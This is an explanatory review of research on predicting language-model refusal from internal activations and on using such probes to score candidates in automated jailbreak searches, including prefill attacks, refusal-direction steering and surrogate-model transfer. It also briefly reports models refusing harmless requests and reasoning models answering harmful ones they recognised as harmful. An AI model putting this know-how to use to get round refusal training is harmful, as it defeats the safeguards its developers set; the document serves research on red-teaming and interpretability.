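# Predicting refusal from a model's internal states, and what it means for jailbreak search

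## What does it mean to use a model's internal states to guide a jailbreak search?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Security researchers look for jailbreaks to measure how well that training holds, and they now automate much of the work. A program produces many versions of a prompt, estimates which come closest to working, and develops those further. It usually bases the estimate on the model's output. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the program can instead use the model's internal states, which often show whether the model will refuse before it writes anything. In a search guided by internal states, a small classifier predicts refusal from those states, and the program uses its predictions to decide which prompts to keep.

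### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

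h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a communication channel in which each layer takes information from the stream, computes with it and adds the result back. An early layer's contribution can therefore persist to the end. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations.

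After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and runs again. A long reply therefore takes hundreds of runs, but the prompt's activations are available after the first run. Attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) therefore measured activations at that token in *Refusal Before Decoding*.

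### What refusal training does

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers then train it to refuse by fine-tuning it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional goal for the models in ChatGPT as either complying fully or refusing outright, depending on the user's intent. The paper proposes training on the safety of the answer instead, an approach OpenAI adopted in its GPT-5 models. A model trained this way may answer a biology question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. A classifier with only the labels "refuse" and "comply" therefore simplifies the range of possible responses.

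Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, observe that safety-trained models often concentrate their refusals in the most probable continuations, while harmful answers can remain among the improbable ones. In their conference slides, Lin and colleagues describe the knowledge as suppressed. On this account, a jailbreak changes the relative probabilities of answers the model could already give.

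Much of the interest in reading refusal from activations goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They subtracted a model's average activations over harmless instructions from its average over harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of 13 open chat models made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) later compared refusals with compliance on harmful prompts only. It found no single direction that cleanly separated the two, though a classifier using the full activations could partly tell them apart.

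### A linear probe, with numbers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The linear kind computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The sigmoid function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, p, which is the estimated probability of refusal. A probe that forecasts the model's behavior in this way is called a behavior predictor.

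Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training had settled on w = (1.5, −1.0) and b = −0.5. Take a request and two rewordings of it:

| Version | h | w·h + b | p (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2.0, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Rewording A | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Rewording B | (0.4, 1.1) | 0.6 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1.0 | 0.27 |

When h has two numbers, the points where w·h + b equals zero form a straight line. The probe predicts refusal on one side of the line and compliance on the other. When h has thousands of numbers, the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line, but the arithmetic is the same.

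Training adjusts w and b to lower a penalty on activations with known labels. The penalty is −ln(p) for an example labeled as a refusal and −ln(1 − p) for any other example. If the model refused rewording B, the forecast of 0.27 gives a penalty of 1.31, whereas a forecast of 0.88 would have given 0.13.

The formula is standard, but the labels, which determine what the probe learns, vary widely. Collu and colleagues drew their refusal class from datasets of harmful or otherwise refusable instructions and their compliance class from ordinary ones. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) instead took its labels from the model's actual responses to 5,234 prompts, which a second language model sorted into 2,728 refusals and 2,506 non-refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), used the same formula with labels for harmful content.

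A probe forecasts a model's behavior only if its labels come from the model's actual responses. Labels based on the prompt's origin instead produce a detector of requests that a model ought to refuse. The two kinds of labels mostly agree on plain requests, which may be why the literature often treats forecasting and detection as the same thing. They disagree when a jailbreak succeeds, because the request is still harmful but the model answers it. Reported accuracies for refusal probes range from about 89 percent to above 99, and interpreting them requires knowing which labels were used. Collu and colleagues caution that even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

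### Who proposes, who scores and who judges

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, selects some, and updates how it proposes new ones. To show where a probe fits, we divide the work into three roles. A proposer writes candidate prompts. A scorer, which is the search's oracle, gives each candidate a number that the search uses to decide whether to keep it. A judge, usually another language model, reads the finished response and decides whether it is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack gets a response the judge classes as harmful.

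Collu and colleagues built their search method on AutoDAN, which has all of these parts. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of prompts, varies their wording, and builds the next population from the best ones. Its scorer calculates how likely the model is to begin its reply to each candidate with an agreeable opening. Collu and colleagues replaced that score with −p, where p is the probe's predicted probability of refusal, so that candidates with a lower predicted chance of refusal rank higher. The model generates full responses only to the top-ranked candidates, and only those go to the judge.

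Scoring is usually the most frequent step because a search discards most of its candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the computation in several attacks. One of them uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output. Each step of this attack scores 128 candidates for every response generated and every verdict from the judge. At the typical lengths in the paper's experiments, that takes about 12,800 tokens for scoring, 250 for the response and 2,000 for the judge. The same attack is larger in its standard configuration, which Nasr and colleagues put at 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string.

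A probe could do this step with less computation. AutoDAN's usual scorer needs every layer of the model, but a probe placed after layer 10 of a 64-layer model needs only the first 10, so the search can skip the rest. Collu and colleagues measured time savings of up to 72 percent per iteration.

Some attacks have no such step to replace. In another method that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, a language model rewrites the prompt once per round after seeing the target's last reply, so every candidate gets a full response and a verdict. A probe would help there only if the design changed, for instance if the attacker's model wrote several drafts and the probe dropped most of them before the target answered any.

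Keeping the judge separate also limits the damage a bad scorer can do. A scorer that ranks candidates badly wastes computation, but it can't by itself add a false success to the final count, as a bad judge can. Collu and colleagues had a person assess 100 of the cases their judge had decided, without seeing its verdicts, and the two agreed on 98.

### When a probe is a useful oracle

A probe is worth using in a search only if it takes little compute to run, ranks new candidates correctly, and stays accurate when the search selects candidates by its scores.

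Running the probe takes very little compute compared with producing the activations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues, who use probes to monitor conversations, reuse activations that the model has already computed in order to answer. A search can't do this for the candidates it discards, because it has to run the model's early layers on each one just to get the activations. Using a probe also requires collecting labeled examples and training it beforehand, and it doesn't reduce the work of writing candidates or judging responses.

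A jailbreak search needs a classifier that can rank prompts, not just sort them into refused and answered. In the example above, the original request and rewording A both fall on the refusal side of the line, so a classifier that labeled both "refused" could be perfectly right. But the search depends on the drop from 0.88 to 0.62 reflecting real progress. Testing whether a classifier can separate recipes from weapons questions reveals little about how well it orders fifty versions of one harmful request. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. It has the same weakness if the test cases are easy to tell apart. Collu and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing a layer. Accuracy on held-out prompts was much the same across the network, but some layers guided the search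 far better than others.

Using a probe to select prompts exposes its errors more than any fixed test does. Suppose that five of 1,000 candidate prompts would work, and that the probe correctly classifies 99 percent of both the working prompts and the failing ones. It would select about five working prompts and about ten failing ones, so about two thirds of its selections would be mistakes. The next round consists of variations on the selected prompts, and a probe that misclassifies one prompt will probably misclassify similar ones. After enough rounds, the search may consist mostly of prompts that the probe gets wrong, even though its accuracy on the original test set is still 99 percent. Any score that stands in for the real goal carries this risk. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had just exploited a weakness in the scoring.

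The word "oracle" also appears in two similar names for different things. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "activation oracles" for language models that answer questions about activations. The "Jailbreak Oracle" of Lin and colleagues is an evaluation tool that searches a model's possible responses to a given prompt for a harmful one whose likelihood is above a set threshold.

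### Access, surrogates and fluency

A probe needs activations, and only some attackers can get them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report on terminology, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In work on language models, the term usually means only that the attacker can read the weights and activations. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish services that return token probabilities from those that return only text. AutoDAN's ordinary scorer needs the probabilities, so neither it nor the probe works on a text-only service.

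Attackers usually get around this by developing the attack on a surrogate model, which is an open model, and then trying the finished prompt on the closed one. Success on the second model is called transfer. The probe can't be used on the closed model, because it is fitted to the surrogate's activations and its predictions are meaningless on another model's. Any search effort the probe saves on the surrogate therefore helps against the closed model only to the extent that the prompt still works there.

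Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through the request, before giving the final answer. A probe on the prompt's last token predicts refusal before any of that text exists. The refusal probe in *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* reads the model's internal state at the token that marks the end of thinking, so it can also use information from the reasoning. In a jailbreak search, this would lose most of the compute saved by probing, because the model would have to write out its reasoning for every candidate prompt.

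Attacks also differ in fluency, meaning whether the prompt reads as ordinary language. The gradient-based attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured changes a string one token at a time, which often leaves it meaningless. Prompts rewritten by a language model tend to stay readable. Fluent prompts don't stand out to a filter that looks for improbable text, but the proposer has fewer changes to try, because each one has to make sense. A probe probably also works better on fluent prompts, because it was trained on ordinary sentences and random-looking strings are very different from those.

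## How accurately can refusal be predicted before the model answers?

A refusal probe can easily distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, but it is much less accurate at predicting which harmful requests a model will refuse. Jailbreak search depends on that second prediction.

### Harmful versus ordinary prompts

Collu and colleagues started with 3,620 harmful requests from five public collections and added ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday tasks. They removed duplicates and requests that other researchers had classed as harmful but that did not lead to refusal in practice. Such collections can differ in style as well as content, and a probe that detects style will seem better at predicting refusal than it is. The team therefore gave a language model pairs of prompts, one harmful and one ordinary, and had it write a harmless request in the style of the harmful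 one and a harmful request in the style of the ordinary one. The final dataset contained 4,982 "refusable" and 5,000 "compliant" prompts.

Collu and colleagues grouped similar prompts and assigned whole groups to training (70 percent), validation (15 percent) or testing (15 percent), because a random split would have placed near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and the test data. They trained a separate probe on every layer of three open models. The table shows the best linear probe in the first half of each model and the probe on its first layer. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

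| Model | Layers | Best layer in first half | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 10 | 99.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 17 | 99.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 32 | 99.5% | 88.2% |

An accuracy of 99.3 percent on a test set of about 1,500 prompts means roughly ten errors. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes. The team chose the best layer after seeing the test results, so each maximum is slightly too high, as they acknowledge. This hardly matters, because the neighboring layers scored within a percentage point of the best one.

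### What the labels measure

The labels are a bigger problem than the choice of layer, because they are based on where each prompt came from, not on how the tested model responded. The filtering step used real refusals, but they came from one aligned model, not from each of the three under test, and the filtering took place before the rewriting. At most 3,620 of the 4,982 refusable prompts can have come from the five collections, so at least 1,362 were new, and the paper describes no refusal check for those.

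A probe that only detects harmful content can therefore do very well on this dataset. How much that matters depends on the model. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026, Alex Kwon reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every plain harmful prompt in one set, while SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 63 percent. A harm detector would therefore also predict refusal for the Qwen model. For SmolLM2, even a perfect harm detector would predict refusal correctly only about 82 percent of the time on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Collu and colleagues note that one model may answer what another refuses, and they list this among the possible confounds in their data.

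The first-layer results also suggest that probes detect harm rather than refusal. A linear probe sorts nearly nine in ten prompts correctly after one layer, when the last token's vector has drawn on the rest of the prompt only once. A decision to refuse seems unlikely to exist that early, so the probe is more likely responding to the vocabulary of harmful requests.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on probes for harmful input. Their probes read the last layer of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and scored above 98 percent when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases without using the language model, scored above 95 percent on most of the same data.

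The probes did far worse on collections absent from their training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 29.0 percent on HarmBench and 41.7 percent on AdvBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on a different collection, flagged no HarmBench prompts. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classed between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had evidently relied on how people phrase requests in those collections.

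This doesn't directly apply to the 99 percent result. Collu and colleagues used style rewriting to weaken this cue, and they trained on a mixture of five harmful collections, whereas Wang and colleagues used one at a time. But their test prompts came from the same collections and the same rewriting model as their training prompts. They have not shown how their probes perform on requests from other sources, where the other probes failed, and they recommend testing this in future work.

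Kwon found a less drastic version of the problem. A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca flagged only 12 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues report false alarms on 40 to 80 percent of the same kind of prompt. The two studies used different models and layers, and either could account for the gap. But Kwon's probe was also worse at recognizing harmful prompts from XSTest, giving them an average score of only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for those from AdvBench. Adding a second source of harmful training prompts raised the average for harmful XSTest prompts to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarms from 12 to 64 percent.

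### Forecasting the decision on harmful requests alone

One way to rule out harm detection is to use only harmful prompts and label each by what the model did. But a well-trained model refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, which leaves too few answered ones for a comparison. Kwon therefore used a prefill, a few opening words that the experimenter writes for the model's reply and the model then continues. With a strongly agreeable opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 97 of 100 harmful prompts. A weaker opening gave a more even split, with the model refusing 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answering 29. Because every prompt in this comparison was harmful and every reply began with the same words, neither the presence of harm nor the opening could distinguish refusals from answers.

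| Basis of the forecast | AUC, refused versus answered |
|---|---|
| Prompt length or number of alarming words | 0.50–0.54 |
| Harm direction, middle layer | 0.64 |
| Average of refused minus average of answered, middle layer | 0.65 |
| The same subtraction, at the best layer and position | 0.73 |
| Linear probe on the full activations, best layer | about 0.85 |

On the same model, a probe separating harmful from harmless prompts reached an AUC of 0.996. When all the prompts are harmful, the best AUC is about 0.85. That is well above chance and could help a jailbreak search, but it is much weaker performance than 99 percent accuracy suggests.

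Kwon repeated the comparison on other models. Full probes reached 0.84 on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 0.70 on the 3B version and 0.94 on the 7B version. Kwon describes the figures as rising with model size, but the 3B model has the lowest figure of the four sizes. On SmolLM2, the full probe reached 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 from simply subtracting averages. Each result comes from 50 to 70 prompts, and picking the best layer afterwards inflates the figures somewhat. For the 1.5B model, the 95 percent interval for the full probe's advantage over the best subtraction runs from 0.05 to 0.33. The comparison also measures refusal under a prefill, and refusal of an ordinary prompt may follow a different pattern.

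A probe at the last token of the prompt cannot account for anything that changes the outcome after that point, however well it is trained. The model computes the activations there before it reaches the strong prefill, so the probe gives exactly the same forecast with or without the prefill, even though the prefill lowers the refusal rate from 100 percent to 3 percent. Kwon's harm probe gave an average score of 0.975 to prompts the model answered and 0.966 to prompts it refused.

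### Is there a refusal direction?

The gap between 0.73 and 0.85 shows that subtracting averages misses a better direction, which training a linear probe finds. The probe also uses a single direction, its list of weights w, and its AUC depends only on the order in which w·h places the prompts. Training takes into account how the entries of the activation vector vary together, whereas subtracting averages ignores this. Kwon concludes from the gap that the decision is spread over many directions rather than encoded in one, but this doesn't follow from the gap alone.

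Some separate evidence suggests that the information is spread across many dimensions. Kwon compressed the activations to the dimensions along which they vary most and trained probes on those. The AUC was 0.74 with three dimensions and reached 0.84 with about 30. But 70 examples are few for such an estimate, and Kwon treats the result as exploratory.

The 2024 refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues also came from subtraction, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, so their labels had the same weakness as those in the 99 percent result. But they chose the direction for its effect on the model's behavior. From one candidate for each combination of layer and token position they considered, they selected a direction that had to make the model refuse harmless requests when added and refuse fewer harmful requests when erased. The selected direction did both in all 13 models. They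 wrote that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Later work has tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the refusal direction from prompts labeled by whether the model refused them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the end of the request, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so harmful requests that the model answered were grouped with harmless ones. For some jailbreaks, they found that the refusal signal weakened but the harmfulness signal remained strong. *HARC* (2026) also finds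 two separable directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model writes anything.

Collu and colleagues' probes read the end of the whole prompt, so information about the coming refusal was probably available to them. But their dataset used the same label for "harmful" and "refusable", so training could not favor information about one over information about the other.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model usually replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that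 the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because that direction may simply make negative words more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the team summarized the work, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by producing the words of a refusal.

Refusals also come in several kinds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. Those for safety and content refusals were similar to one another, while those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities were further away. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect on behavior: as the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. *Minionese*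 (2026), which reviews this literature, also cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found whole families of directions that can control refusal. "The refusal direction" is therefore best understood as one of several directions that can change how often a model refuses, and not necessarily the best one for predicting individual refusals.

Harmfulness still matters to the decision. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 240 AdvBench prompts that Kwon tested, half with alarming words and half without. Alarming words did matter for harmless prompts. The model refused 59 percent of the alarming ones from XSTest and 8 percent of the ordinary ones from Alpaca, though the two sets also differ in other ways. Kwon had earlier concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but withdrew that claim after finding that refusals of harmless but alarming prompts had produced much of the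 apparent separation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks

A jailbreak search produces disguised harmful requests rather than plain ones, and the closest large test on such prompts is in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025). They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, all built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A separate model judged from each response whether the attempt had succeeded, so the labels describe what each model did.

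The team balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes, so random guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Probes using the last prompt token's activations, averaged over all layers, predicted the outcome with more than 80 percent accuracy on three models and at least 70 percent on the other two. These figures are probably somewhat high, because every attack method appeared in both the training and the test data, and a random split can also put the same harmful request, disguised differently, in both sets.

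Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method at a time. Average accuracy ranged from 41 to 79 percent, depending on the model and the type of probe. The best results came from Ministral-8B, which the paper describes as lacking safety fine-tuning. The linear probes averaged 47 percent on Gemma-7B, 62 and 64 percent on the two Llama models, 79 percent on Ministral and 41 percent on Qwen2.5-7B.

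A coin toss may be too low a baseline for some of these probes. Each left-out method appears to contribute all 300 of its attempts to the test, without balancing successes and failures. If so, predicting failure for every attempt on Llama-3.2-3B would have been right at least 86 percent of the time, because no method succeeded more than 14 percent of the time. The linear probe averaged 64 percent.

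Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, which would explain why a probe trained on some attacks fails on others. They add that the attacks could still share a feature in a form their probes can't detect. They measured accuracy, but a jailbreak search depends on ranking prompts correctly. An unfamiliar attack might shift all the scores in one direction, which would ruin accuracy without changing the order of the prompts. Computing the AUC separately for each attack method left out of training would have shown whether the probe still ranked that method's prompts correctly.

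### Information the model uses

A probe can detect information that has no influence on what the model does. For instance, the activations might reflect a request's topic, which might correlate with refusal in the training data even if the model doesn't rely on it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether its behavior changes. They also need a control, because any large enough change can disturb a model.

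Under the strong prefill, Kwon replaced the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts, and the model went back to refusing, in nearly every case in the larger of two sets of tests. As a control, Kwon used the average from harmless prompts instead. This worked equally well, so the effect came from interrupting the reply. Without the control, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence that restoring the information about harm restores refusal.

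A milder change, adding only the harm direction to the activations throughout the reply, had a more specific effect. It restored refusals for 48 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 14 percent for random directions of the same size, so the model appears to use this information, at least in part. Kwon then added a different direction, the average activation for refused prompts minus the average for answered ones. In the middle layer, this direction had predicted the outcome about as well as the harm direction (AUC 0.65 against 0.64), but adding it there restored at most 7 percent of refusals. Adding it in the layer where it predicted best restored none.

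Kwon got the strongest effect from a direction computed from the reply, as the difference between the model's average activations early in a refusal and early in a compliant answer. Adding this direction restored refusal for 74 percent of prompts not used to compute it, while a random direction of equal size restored none. In a second model, Phi-3-mini, it restored refusal for 69 percent. A probe on the prompt would not have found this direction, because the activations it comes from don't exist until the model starts to reply.

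Kirch and colleagues ran a similar test with their own probes on 100 plain harmful requests. They shifted the activations to move the probe's forecast toward success or failure, and limited the size of the shift to keep the models' general abilities roughly intact. Without a shift, the five models complied with an average of 21 percent of the requests. The two kinds of probe had differed only modestly in forecasting accuracy, but their shifts had different effects. Shifts based on a small neural network probe raised compliance to 41 percent or lowered it to about 5 percent. Shifts based on the linear probe raised it only to 28 percent or lowered it only to 15 percent, and the increase is within the reported margins of error.

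## When do reasoning models settle whether to refuse?

A probe at the end of the prompt predicts refusal at the point where an ordinary chat model starts its answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often a long one, so it could decide whether to refuse at several points. It may decide while reading the prompt and then write reasoning to match, or it may decide during the reasoning. It may also reason toward a refusal but then comply when it switches to the final answer.

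A prompt probe is most useful when the outcome settles early. If the outcome depends on the reasoning, it also depends partly on chance, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and can write a different chain each time. If the model would refuse a prompt on 60 percent of runs, the best possible forecast from the prompt is a 0.6 probability of refusal, and a probe that predicts refusal will be wrong on four runs in ten.

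An outcome can also be readable before it is final. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows this for arithmetic. It counts a model as committed to the right answer only once the model would give that answer at every later checkpoint. The models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but they tended to lose the answer during the reasoning and committed only near its end. Likewise, a probe that predicts refusal at the first token might detect a leaning that the reasoning can still overturn.

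### Rerunning the same prompt

Running the same prompt many times is one way to test whether the chain of thought affects refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this with four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B are distilled, meaning their developers trained them to imitate the output of a larger "teacher" model. OpenAI instead trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, and taught it to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought.

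The team collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public sets, and added 500 borderline ones for this test because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought, and five answers for each chain. A judge saw only the prompt and the answer. It scored a refusal 0 and any other answer up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing the answer was.

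The comparison uses the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated it over all 25 scores for a prompt, and then within each chain's five scores. Three invented prompts show what the two numbers can reveal, if every answer scores either 0 or 1:

| Prompt | Answers scoring 1, for each of the five chains | Spread over all 25 answers | Average spread within a chain |
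|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model answers prompts A and B equally often. With A, the chain fully determines whether it does. With B, the chain makes no difference, and the outcome is still open when the reasoning ends. The averages for the real prompts were:

| Model | Mean score | Spread over all answers | Spread within a chain |
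|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of each drop comes from the small samples. If a prompt gets 24 refusals and, purely by chance, one full answer, the spread over all 25 scores is about 0.20. But four of the five chains have no spread and the fifth has 0.40, so the average spread within a chain is 0.08. Cases like this may explain some of the halving in the two DeepSeek models. GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold drop is too large to explain this way, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found some prompts resembling A in every model.

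A spread of zero, however, doesn't show that the prompt settled whether the model would refuse. Prompt C would also have a spread of zero if the model reasoned through the request afresh each time and always ended up refusing.

### One sentence or the whole chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025) to find where in the chain of reasoning the outcome settles. They cut a chain after its first sentence, had the model write the rest of the reasoning and an answer ten times, and scored the ten answers. They then repeated this for each later sentence. The outcome is still open at any cut where the ten answers disagree.

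They applied this to 32 prompts per model, chosen from those most like prompt A, with a spread of at least 0.43 over all answers and at most 0.03 within a chain. The results therefore describe prompts where the chain matters a great deal and don't show how common such prompts are.

On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the disagreement fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after a single sentence. On GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole chain, which is closer to what one would expect if the model evaluated the request as it reasoned.

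The team then took opening sentences that the Llama model had written and had it continue each one 15 times. Openings that differed by only a few words, and that most readers would consider equivalent, could lead to opposite outcomes. For one prompt, the continuations of one opening had an average score of 0.98, while those of a close paraphrase all scored 0.00.

The same openings had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper lists 28 openings for six prompts, and 23 of them put both models on the same side of 0.5. In the other five cases, the Qwen model leaned toward answering and the Llama model toward refusing. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited these associations from DeepSeek-R1, but they didn't test this. A test would need a model with a different teacher, since the same openings might sway any small reasoning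 model. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to attribute to distillation, because that model is more than twice the size.

Resampling also has a limitation. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often write a deleted idea again later, so although resampling can show by which sentence the outcome has settled, that sentence may not have caused it.

### Conflicting signals in the activations

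Activations give less clear evidence about the same distilled models. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary chat models of the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models. The two kinds of model looked fairly similar while reading a harmful prompt. At the first token of the reasoning, the refusal signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models, though much less in the 7B Qwen model than in the Llama one. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37 to 4 percent on the Llama model and from 49 to 20 percent on the Qwen model, which is consistent with the outcome depending heavily on how the reasoning begins.

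*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) tracked a refusal probe's score through the reasoning of the same two models, among others. The score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that the Llama model is on course to refuse until just before it answers, but resampling suggests that its outcome is often settled by the first sentence.

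The probe's labels could explain much of the conflict. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and on answers to ordinary chat messages, so a high score in the middle of the reasoning may mean only that the model has recognized harm. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found that recognizing harm and refusing were separate in medical models. While the model was still reading, signs of concern about safety appeared for 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse and for none of 20 benign ones. The refusal itself mostly formed once the model began to write. The model answered some unsafe requests that had raised the same concerns.

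The reasoning seems to contribute to these failures. When Yin and colleagues stopped it early and made the models answer immediately, the models refused more often.

### Forecasts from unfinished reasoning

A forecaster can also read some of the reasoning before making a prediction. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how much this helps and whether activations predict the outcome better than the text does. They used five open models whose reasoning training had weakened their refusals. As in Kwon's comparison, all the prompts were harmful and the labels were based on what the model did.

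Their linear probe read the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence. They compared it with language models and classifiers that read the chain of thought as text. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if most of the answers forecast as safe really are safe and the forecaster also catches most of the safe ones. A perfect forecaster scores 100. These results are for the model s1.1-7B, after it had finished reasoning:

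| Forecaster | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Small text classifier trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat the full GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning. The reasoning text was often misleading, since the model could call a request illegal and still give instructions, or write something that looked dangerous and then refuse.

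The probe's lead is less clear at ranking, which is what a jailbreak search needs. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how a forecaster ranks the examples. On s1.1-7B the probe won by that measure too. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B it scored 54.2, against 61.1 for a harmfulness classifier that read the chain paragraph by paragraph. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the two were about even. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and a current one might read the same text better.

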